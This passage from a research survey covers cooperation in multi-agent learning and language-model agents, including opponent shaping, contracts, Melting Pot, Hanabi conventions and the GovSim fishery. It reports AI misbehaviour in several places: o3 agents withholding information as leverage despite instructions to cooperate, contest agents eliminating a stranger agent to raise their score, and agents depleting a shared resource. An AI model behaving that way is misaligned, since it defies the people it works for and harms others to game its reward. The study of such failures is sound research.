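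Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine each agent's behavior, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change as θ₁ changes, and ∇₂ the same for θ₂. Agent 1 updates its behavior by

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is ordinary learning, with step size δ. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when the other agent changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's behavior affects the direction in which the other agent learns. The number η is the other agent's assumed step size.

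Suppose θ₁ is how strongly agent 1 copies its partner's last move, and θ₂ is how often the partner cooperates. Copying more slightly lowers agent 1's return now (∇₁V₁ = −0.1), but agent 1 benefits when the partner cooperates more (∇₂V₁ = 2), and copying increases the partner's gain from cooperating (∇₁∇₂V₂ = 0.5). With both step sizes at 1, an ordinary learner changes θ₁ by −0.1 and copies less, while a LOLA agent changes it by −0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and copies more.

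Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
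| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Nobody had programmed this strategy or rewarded the agents for each other's success, so it is a much stronger example of emergent cooperation than the guilty cleaners. The middle row shows that shaping is not the same as generosity, because the LOLA agent gained more than its partner, although both did better than two ordinary learners.

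The researchers then used the Coin Game, a grid-world dilemma by Lerer and Peysakhovich, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colors. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its color. If both take every coin they can reach, each averages zero points because the losses cancel the gains. Ordinary learners did this, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own color.

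LOLA had access to the exact parameters of its partner's network, which an agent would rarely have. When it had to estimate them from the partner's behavior, the share of own-color coins fell to about 60%. *COLA* (2022) notes that the method is also inconsistent when both agents use LOLA, because each assumes its partner is an ordinary learner. Each expects to shape the other without adapting in return, which the paper calls "arrogant" behavior.

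LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which brings the idea to language models, describes later methods that look further. In model-free opponent shaping, an outer agent adjusts an inner agent that plays the game, and learns from how the opponent changes over many updates. Shaper, a simpler version, combines the two agents in one network with a memory.

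By 2025, researchers had a method that works with more than two agents, each of which may see only part of the environment. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes this method, Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would normally expect. For two agents, the method replaces agent 1's advantage with

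A₁ now + βγ × (discounted sum of A₁ so far) × A₂ now

where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount factor. Suppose βγ = 1 and an action costs agent 1 one point of advantage but gives agent 2 two points. If agent 1's past advantages add up to 1, the result is −1 + 1 × 2 = 1, and the agent learns to help. If they add up to −1, the result is −3, and it learns not to. The formula thus favors helping the other agent when things have been going well and harming it when they have been going badly. Reciprocity is closer to the surface here than in LOLA, which makes the resulting cooperation more useful in practice but less of a discovery by the agents.

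### Contracts between learners

Agents can also change each other's incentives by agreement. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract before the game begins, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts. The agents can still act as they like, but the game then automatically transfers reward between them according to what they do. In Cleanup, for example, an agent could offer some of its reward for each piece of waste that another agent removes.

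In theory, such contracts can solve any social dilemma, under demanding conditions. Every agent must see the full state of the game, and one fixed agent must propose the contract. The contract must be able to depend on every state and every combination of actions, and payments must be able to reach the largest total that an agent could earn. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that under these conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible joint reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium remains a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats.

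The proof relies on the proposer's selfishness. The other agents accept only if the contract leaves them at least as well off as without it. The proposer can therefore keep, at most, the highest possible joint reward minus what the others would earn without a contract. It reaches this limit by maximizing the joint reward and taking all the gain.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, the highest joint reward is −2, and the other player gets −2 without a contract, which leaves 0 for the proposer. A fine of 1.5 for defecting, paid to the other player, makes cooperation the better move for both. The proposer also charges the other player a signing fee of 1, so the proposer finishes with 0 and the other player still gets −2. The contract produces full cooperation, but the proposer gets all the benefit. Letting several agents make proposals does not reliably fix this, because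 the equilibria may then fall short of the best joint reward. Limiting payments could make the result fairer but might also reduce the total.

The experiments used much simpler contracts than the theorem allows. The researchers wrote a contract template for each game and left one number for the agents to agree on. In Cleanup, the number was the payment per piece of waste cleaned, from 0 to 0.2 points. In Harvest, it was the charge for eating an apple with few other apples nearby, up to 10 points. The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents and compared contracts with purely selfish training, voluntary gifts, and a single controller that chose everyone's actions to maximize joint reward.

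In the prisoner's dilemma, standard reinforcement learning with contracts reached the best joint reward. It did worse in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents judged contracts before they had learned how to play under them. The researchers therefore split training into two stages. Agents first practiced under random contracts, then kept that behavior fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, contracts matched or beat the single controller in Cleanup, Harvest, and a traffic game where cars must let an ambulance through. The exception was two-agent Harvest, where selfish agents did best because there was so much room.

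In these games, cooperation depended on enforcement. The agents chose the terms and whether to sign, but the researchers decided which behavior the contracts would reward or punish. CT-Bench's language models had to work out more of the terms themselves, and often did it badly.

The theorem also fails when contracts cannot cover everything that matters. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) give the example of two firms whose AI agents develop software together. A contract can forbid an agent from contributing nothing, but it cannot require high effort if nobody can measure effort. They prove that self-interested agents then lose some joint reward under every available contract, while agents that care enough about the joint reward can avoid the loss. The proof assumes that, in some situations, no equilibrium under the contract gives the best outcome, which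 is close to assuming the conclusion. Still, the result explains why perfect contracts in a fully visible grid world may be a poor guide to settings where less can be observed.

### Among strangers in Melting Pot

Most of these agents played with the partners they had trained with. As the lever game and DORA showed, such agents may only have learned one another's habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepMind's set of tests for this problem.

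Melting Pot separates the physical game, called the substrate, from the players. Researchers may train their agents, the focal population, on a substrate for as long as they like. The test then adds a background population of agents that the focal agents have never encountered. A substrate and a background population together form a scenario. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with 2 to 16 players. The substrates included versions of Cleanup and Harvest.

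The background agents are also reinforcement learners, but the designers shape their behavior with special rewards and simple scripts. One in Cleanup, for example, cleans only when others do. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and must deal with a few unfamiliar background agents. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the background agents' conventions. A third mode uses copies of one focal agent for every player, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

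The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. DeepMind's researchers rescaled it so that 0 was the worst agent's result and 1 was the best agent's. Usually the worst agent moved at random and the best had trained on the test scenario itself.

The researchers trained three learning algorithms for a billion steps on each game, along with "prosocial" versions that shared their rewards. In Cleanup, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random, but across all the games they scored lower than the selfish ones. One reason is that an agent with a shared reward is rewarded for others' work, so it can learn to do little itself. Another is that prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training. In the stag hunt, two of the three prosocial versions did about as well as selfish agents among familiar partners, but scored close to random among strangers because defectors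 could exploit them.

The ranking changes if the background agents' rewards also count. On average, these agents earned more alongside prosocial agents. A person who met a prosocial agent would usually benefit from its generosity, even if the agent's own score suffered.

*Melting Pot 2.0*, by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), expanded the tests to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and let players have different roles. Prosocial agents again had lower scores overall but did best in Cleanup and several other dilemmas, this time including the stag hunt. Their weakness among strangers therefore depends on the algorithm and the scenarios as well as the shared reward.

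The new version also included a form of the Coin Game, in which none of the tested algorithms learned to cooperate, even though their rescaled scores were high. The scores were high because the random agent, which set the bottom of the scale, had done so badly. For instance, if a random agent averages −100 and the best agent averages 10, an agent that defects and averages 0 gets a rescaled score of 100/110, or 0.91. The researchers discovered the problem by watching the agents play.

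### The 2023 contest

In 2023, researchers from DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and several universities ran a public contest based on Melting Pot, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024). More than 600 people took part. Teams entered agents for four games: Cleanup, a prisoner's dilemma on a map, a contest over territory, and a game in which players must agree on which color of berry to plant. The organizers tested agents from 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier result.

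The winning entry used hand-written rules for each of the four games. Its agents followed these rules to find their way, dodge attacks, and tell their own side from strangers. Other successful teams used reinforcement learning, often with altered rewards. One team rewarded its agents for cleaning, and another added everyone's rewards together.

Only the focal agents' rewards counted, so it was useful for them to distinguish each other from the background agents. In one territory game, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent, which they were supposed to get along with, and then divided the land peacefully between themselves. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background agents with little, and that this problem was worse for hand-written rules than for learned behavior. The top two teams also did very well in some games and badly in others.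 Of eight teams examined in detail, the overall winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma.

The organizers had expected entrants to train agents that could not tell which players were strangers, and had not anticipated hand-written rules for identifying them. They concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game and used several measures of the whole group's welfare. High scores in the contest are therefore weak evidence of cooperation, and none of the winner's cooperation was emergent.

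### Concordia

The next contest used text instead of pixels, and its organizers' proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, presents it as a successor for language-model agents. In Concordia, players say in ordinary language what they want to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens and reports the results. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, which used five settings: friends choosing a pub, haggling, the formation of a state, workers considering collective action, and a reality show.

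Entrants wrote the code around a language model that they did not train or choose. This code could store memories, do calculations or organize what the model read. Because entrants did not choose the model, teams with more money could not use a stronger one. As in Melting Pot, agents met unfamiliar partners in both resident and visitor mode. Some partners were naively generous, some were stubborn, and others cooperated only if the rest did. After a ranking round in new scenarios, the five best entries played one another to decide the winner.

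Concordia addresses the loophole in the earlier contest by measuring the proportion of all players who follow jointly cooperative strategies, so eliminating a stranger should not help. This requires the designers to decide in advance which strategies count as cooperative. They also chose scenarios in which an agent can reach its own goal only by finding gains for others too. The contest is therefore a better test of whether agents can cooperate than of whether they would resist a profitable betrayal.

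Smith and colleagues found that some agents negotiated moderately well but that agents struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. An agent can accept a fair price without changing anyone else's mind, but a strike fails if the other workers stay at their jobs. The language models' existing knowledge of how people cooperate apparently helped less with persuasion and enforcement. These results are from 2024, and newer models may be more persuasive. Any cooperation they show in such a contest would still be hard to attribute to the models alone, because entrants knew that the organizers would reward it and could design their agents accordingly.

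## Games in which all players share one score

Common-payoff games remove the conflict of interest behind social dilemmas, but teams still fail, usually because partners interpret the same situation differently. In one such game, some language models failed in a way that looks like unwillingness to cooperate.

### How a hint can carry extra meaning

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25.

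On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, which the team recovers by discarding cards or completing stacks. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it has lost all three.

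In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Telling players the color and rank of 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints. A hint can cover several cards at once, but good teams also have to read more into hints than their literal content. Suppose only 1s are playable and someone tells you that one of your cards is red. It is probably the red 1, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. Even beginners reason this way, and it works between strangers.

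HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, uses a private convention to advise four teammates with a single hint. Each player holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, so there are eight possible pieces of advice, numbered 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, because a player can give a color hint or a rank hint to any of four teammates. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for each teammate's best advice, divides the sum by 8, and uses the kind of hint to signal the remainder.

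Suppose the advice for the four teammates is 3, 6, 1 and 5. The sum is 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. The last teammate can see the other three hands and work out their advice, which adds up to 10. Only 5 gives a total with a remainder of 7, so this player's advice must be 5, which means "discard your second card." Someone who doesn't know the code learns only the literal hint, for example that one player has a blue card. A program with a similar code averaged 24.89 points in five-player games and scored a perfect 25 in 91.5% of them.

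### Strong with copies, lost with strangers

Reinforcement learning agents invent their own conventions. Bard and colleagues report average scores of 20.64, 22.73 and 23.92 points for three learning agents in two-player self-play. The two that also played in teams of five scored only 15.26 and 16.80, well below the hand-written programs. Separate training runs of the same method could reach similar scores with quite different conventions. One agent gave color hints to mean that its partner could discard the fourth card, while another used each color to point to a different card to play.

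When Bard and colleagues paired agents from different training runs, scores fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. Their scoring exaggerates the drop, because they followed the official rule that a team that loses all its lives gets nothing, however many cards it has played. Hu and colleagues let such teams keep their points, but their agents still averaged only 2.52 with agents from other runs, compared with 23.97 with the partners they had trained with. In one case, an agent hinted a particular color to mean "discard your first card," and its partner understood "play your second card." Mismatched conventions like these probably also caused DORA's trouble with unfamiliar allies in Diplomacy.

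These codes are emergent, but the willingness to cooperate is not, since it came with the shared score.

### Training against arbitrary codes

The lever game showed the idea behind other-play, Hu and colleagues' remedy: avoid any choice that a stranger could just as reasonably make differently. In Hanabi, the colors are interchangeable. Swapping red and blue throughout changes nothing about the game, so a code in which red means "play" and blue means "discard" is arbitrary. Ordinary self-play looks for a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximizes

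average over all relabelings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy with the colors shuffled. Five colors allow 120 relabelings. In practice, each agent sees a randomly recolored version of each training game. If one agent hints red to mean "play," its partner may see green, so the code earns nothing and the agents stop using it.

The table gives average two-player scores. In the card-prediction task, agents also learn to predict whether each of their own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

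| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play narrowed the gap and barely lowered scores with familiar partners. Card prediction alone narrowed it slightly more, apparently by pushing agents to rely on what hints literally reveal. Other-play also leaves some private codes intact. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card," which survives recoloring because it treats all colors alike.

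Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They scored higher with the other-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. However, a hand-written program from 2017 had already averaged about 15 with people.

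Other-play also assumes that everyone who builds an agent agrees to use it. Even if they do, differences in their code might lead their agents to different conventions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, by varying details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The small difference is reassuring, but one team wrote all 22 versions and discarded 11 because they played too poorly.

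### Hanabi in 2025 and 2026

Two-player self-play is now close to solved, so research has moved to play with unfamiliar partners, especially people. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) released 3,079 human games and built stand-ins for human players from a private collection of more than 100,000 games. Researchers can test their agents with these stand-ins online and compare results on a public leaderboard. But *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a team's score only weakly predicted how much the person liked playing with the AI.

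Language models play Hanabi less well than specialized agents but cooperate better with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Models that reason at length before answering generally averaged more than 13 points, and the others fewer than 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18, depending on the prompt and team size. Experienced people score roughly 18 to 23, and the best self-play programs more than 23. Scores depend heavily on the prompts and test setup. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points with two players in this study, compared with 6 in *SPIN-Bench*.

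When Ramesh and colleagues mixed different language models in a team, the team's score fell between the scores that the weaker and the stronger model reached with copies of themselves. Reinforcement learners' scores had collapsed in the same situation. Language models were trained on many of the same explanations of how people play, which may give them common conventions. They may also have few private codes that a different model would not understand. These models get middling scores, which players can reach with any partner by taking hints more or less literally.

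The skill also seems to transfer to another game. After the researchers trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on Hanabi games, it came within 3 points of OpenAI's o4-mini, and its score in a different cooperative guessing game rose by 11 percentage points.

### One light, two "natural" meanings

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play Cat & Dog, a much simpler game in which the players have no shared convention to fall back on. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Alice can also end the game for a reward of 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

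If both know that "on" means cat, the light earns them 10 points. Without an agreement, Bob is equally likely to guess right or wrong, so guessing averages 0 points and he does better to decline. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so it is the best choice with a stranger.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged in its reasoning that neither meaning was better, but turned the light on for a cat because that was "usually" how it worked. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural convention was "on" for a dog. Both had instructions to do well with unfamiliar partners.

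More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe solution, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light no matter which animal it saw. Among models from 2026, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Models also could not rely on a copy of themselves to reason the same way. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical model, it stopped removing the wall in most games and left the light on, which gave Bob no information.

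Hayler and colleagues improved coordination by giving all players the same short text of general principles for coordinating. Different models then consistently chose the safe 5 points. Like other-play, this method relies on an agreement made in advance, but the agreement covers how to approach any such game, not what the light means. The models coordinated at least as much because of the instructions as because of their own reasoning.

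### Overcooked and its successor

Overcooked, based on a video game, tests how well players coordinate their movements. Two cooks in a small grid-world kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each soup. In some kitchens, the cooks mainly have to stay out of each other's way. In another, a counter separates them, so one has to pass ingredients to the other.

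*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of training agents to play a cooking game with people. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others with a model that imitated recorded human play. The self-play agents did very well together but much worse with people, because their play depended on a partner moving as efficiently and predictably as a copy would. Agents trained with the human model generally did better with people, although the model was a crude imitation.

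The kitchens may test less coordination than this suggests. Everyone sees the whole kitchen, so the cooks have nothing to tell each other. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Dizdarević and colleagues argue that self-play agents fail with strangers mainly because strangers lead them into situations they never met in training. When the researchers added such situations to the training, separately trained agents coordinated well in the original game without any special method for choosing conventions. Training with a human model could therefore help partly because of the variety of situations it creates.

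OvercookedV2 adds chance and gives the cooks different information. For example, the recipe customers want can change, and only one cook sees it. That cook then has to convey the recipe through its actions. Wider training was not enough to solve these kitchens, so they test something closer to interpreting hints in Hanabi.

### Free information that some models kept

Yadav and colleagues built a game in which the players share a goal and coordination is trivial. Ten copies of a language model act as employees of one company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, divided among the agents at the start. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can send any number of requests and replies without penalty, and they keep a copy of any piece they send.

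Every completed task earns $10,000. Each agent's prompt includes instructions to maximize the company's total revenue and cooperate with the others. The best policy is to request everything you need, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent can request pieces in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 200 tasks in ten of these two-round cycles (10 × 2 × 10). A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling.

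The agents share a score only because their instructions specify one. Each agent also has its own revenue, which depends on the tasks it submits, and the prompt lists every agent's revenue. Sending information does not change the sender's revenue, so a purely selfish agent would have no direct reason either to share or to refuse.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the ceiling, o3-mini 50%, and o3, which is more capable than o3-mini, only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. If the score is low when the system sends all the requests, that should mean agents are not answering them. When the system instead answers every request truthfully, a low score should mean agents are not asking for what they need or not submitting finished tasks.

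The table gives completed tasks as a share of the ceiling. The last column shows how many of the agents' logged thoughts contained language about withholding, bargaining or putting themselves first.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Thoughts about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0.0% |
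| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

With automatic replies, o3 completed 95% of the possible tasks, so it was able to play the game. With automatic requests, it completed only 15%. Its logged thoughts suggest that it withheld information deliberately. They describe one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip" and include a plan to wait for replies before sending anything. The researchers counted such thoughts by searching for key phrases, including the word "leverage," which can simply mean "use," so their figure of 39.3% may be too high. But the same search found nothing in the thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

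Withholding information did not benefit o3's agents either. They completed an average of 3.4 tasks each, compared with 16 for Gemini's. Withholding information works as leverage only if another agent gives way, and ten copies of the same model get very little done when each waits for the others to send something first.

The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also describe as uncooperative. Automating requests cut its result from 50% to 17%. If it had simply been unwilling to share, automating another part of its job should not have lowered its result. It still answered 77% of the automatic requests, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95% in normal play. Its thoughts, which come from runs in which it did poorly, almost never mention withholding. The automatic requests may have filled its prompt with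 so many messages that it neglected its own tasks. That would be a failure of ability, so this condition does not isolate willingness as cleanly as the researchers intended.

The same problem probably explains part of o3's result, since o3 submitted only 43% of its finished tasks when requests were automatic. The case that o3 was unwilling therefore rests on the 15% figure, its thoughts about bargaining, and its response to payment, taken together.

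### Instructions, payments and hidden progress

The researchers then changed the normal game in three ways. They spelled out the best policy in the prompt, paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, or hid the revenue list, system messages and the agents' records of their earlier thoughts. The table shows the change in completed tasks.

| Model | Explicit instructions | Payment for sharing | Hidden progress |
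|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +74% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | 0% |

A small payment, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. That was still only half the maximum.

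Yadav and colleagues conclude that instructions help models that lack ability, while payments help models that are unwilling. Only o3 fits the claim about payments. Every other model gained more from instructions than from payments, including GPT-5-mini, which they count among the unwilling. This is not surprising, because the instructions explain how to organize the work and also tell agents to send what others request. GPT-5-mini may have been willing to share once it understood that sharing was part of the job.

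Hiding progress helped some models, perhaps because a list of everyone's revenue makes the task look like a contest. But the researchers removed three things at once, so something other than the list may explain the improvement. The change for o3 and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 were both within the margin of error. GPT-4.1-mini improved by 114%, from 12 tasks to 25, but that is still only an eighth of the maximum.

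### What eight models can show about capability

Yadav and colleagues state that capability does not predict cooperation. They compared each model's completed tasks with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found a correlation of 0.16 (p = 0.71). With only eight models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so it does not rule out a relationship.

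The number of completed tasks also depends on both willingness and ability, which the rest of the study is designed to separate. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini, the paper's main example of a stronger model cooperating less, comes from normal play. In the condition meant to measure cooperation, the two are nearly tied at 15% and 17%. Google's two models show the opposite pattern, with Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the weaker Flash in every condition.

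Training may matter more than general capability. The three models that did worst with automatic requests all come from OpenAI, while the Google and Anthropic models all did well. Four models from one company and four from three others cannot settle that question either. The results do support a more modest conclusion, that a model can be capable of playing this game almost perfectly and still fail to share free information when told to. One clear case is enough for that, and o3 provides it. (Whether stronger models also cooperate less when cooperation is costly is a separate question, which games with shared resources address.)

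### Larger teams

When Yadav and colleagues doubled the team to 20 agents, the most tasks it could complete rose to 400. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 73% of that maximum, down from 79% with 10 agents. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51%, and o3 stayed below 20%. The researchers report a far steeper decline in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, such as from 95% to 47% for o3-mini. But most of that decline comes from a change in measure, because their figures for 20 agents equal completed tasks divided by 400. DeepSeek-R1 did get much worse, completing about as many tasks with 20 agents as with 10.

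*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game where the team succeeds or fails together. In one task, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard uses the sticks to make a staff. Each agent takes one action per round, sees only its own surroundings, and learns about the others through chat. Completion rates on 100 tasks were 52% for Gemini 3 Flash, 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36% for GPT-5 Mini, and 20% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

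Without chat, Gemini's success rate fell to 23%. Giving the silent agents a human-written plan did not help (18%), perhaps because they could not adjust it when something went wrong. A single agent with every role and item succeeded 29% of the time, but it had far fewer actions, so this comparison does not show how much of the team's advantage came from coordination.

Letting one agent see all messages and direct the others raised the rate to 60%, but the gain may be smaller than it looks. Several of these percentages are possible only if the researchers used fewer than 100 tasks, and they match a 35-task subset on which ordinary teams reached 54%. If the researchers used that subset, the gain was two tasks.

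The failures in AgentWorld look like inability. Shu and colleagues sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini's games into six categories, none of which involved withholding information. Of these messages, 38% were out of date or redundant, such as a question about sticks after the wizard had finished the staff. In others, agents confused their roles, named the wrong item or announced success too early. The researchers report that less than a third of all actions contributed to success, but they counted every action in a failed game as useless. In the games Gemini won, about 61% of actions contributed.

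AgentWorld provides little evidence about the effect of team size, because it does not break down success rates by number of agents and 45 of its 100 tasks use teams of three. The kind of task clearly matters, since models did best at survival tasks and much worse at tasks that required close timing or trading. A 20-agent trading team still succeeded in only six rounds.

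## Shared resources and enforcement among language models

o3's agents withheld information even though they would have lost nothing by sharing it. When agents share a limited resource, however, cooperating requires each agent to leave something it could have taken. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether language models will do this. Other researchers have since added newer models, laws and contracts.

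### Two months of fishing

Five agents, normally copies of one model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The game then reveals the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody catches anything again. A run lasts up to 12 months, and each agent's reward is its own total catch. Two other versions, set on a pasture and a river, use the same arithmetic.

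When the lake holds 100 tons of fish, the five agents can catch 10 tons each, and the remaining 50 tons double to 100. Suppose four agents catch 10 tons in the first month and the fifth catches 20. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. If everyone catches only 6 tons in the second month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. The greedy agent then has 26 tons and the others have 16 each, compared with 20 each if everyone had caught 10 both times. The greedy agent therefore gains if the others help refill the lake. If everyone instead catches 10 tons in the second month, 30 remain and grow to 60. Another month of 10-ton catches leaves 10 tons, which grow to 20, too little for everyone to catch 10 in the fourth month.

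If all five catch 20 tons at the start, they empty the lake and end up with 20 tons each, whereas fishing at the sustainable rate for 12 months would give them 120 tons each.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models from 2024 and earlier, with instructions meant to favor neither generosity nor greed. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. The other eight models in the main comparison never did, and most of them usually exhausted the resource in the first month. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-turbo was two runs.

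### Talk, arithmetic and a greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested the value of talking by removing the discussions for the four best models, and overuse rose by 22%. But their measure counts only the times when a single agent takes more than the whole group sustainably could. If five agents each take 15 tons from a full lake, they overfish it badly, yet none of them is counted, so the 22% rise is weak evidence about ordinary overfishing. The conversations were mostly bargaining and exchanges of information. Only about 1% of messages made excuses or threatened punishment.

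The researchers also tried a question people use in moral reasoning, "What if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, which was given as a number. Average survival rose by four months. But the sentence also supplied the result of a calculation that many models got wrong, so the number may have helped more than the moral idea did.

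Separate test questions support this reading. Models that could work out a sustainable catch from what they expected the others to do survived longer, and accuracy on this test accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most failures came from models being unable to foresee the effects of greed. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because stronger models tend to do better on any test. The payoffs make the conclusion more convincing, since an agent that empties the lake for 20 tons when it could have had 120 is also acting against its own interest.

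An outsider could disrupt cooperation where it did develop. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch from 66 tons to 35. In one of the better runs, the established agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Newer models at the lake

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery on a small budget, with three runs per setting for the original models. Large models could sustain the fish stock with or without the added sentence, while small ones failed without it. In mixed groups of DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model could lead the weaker one to fish more sustainably.

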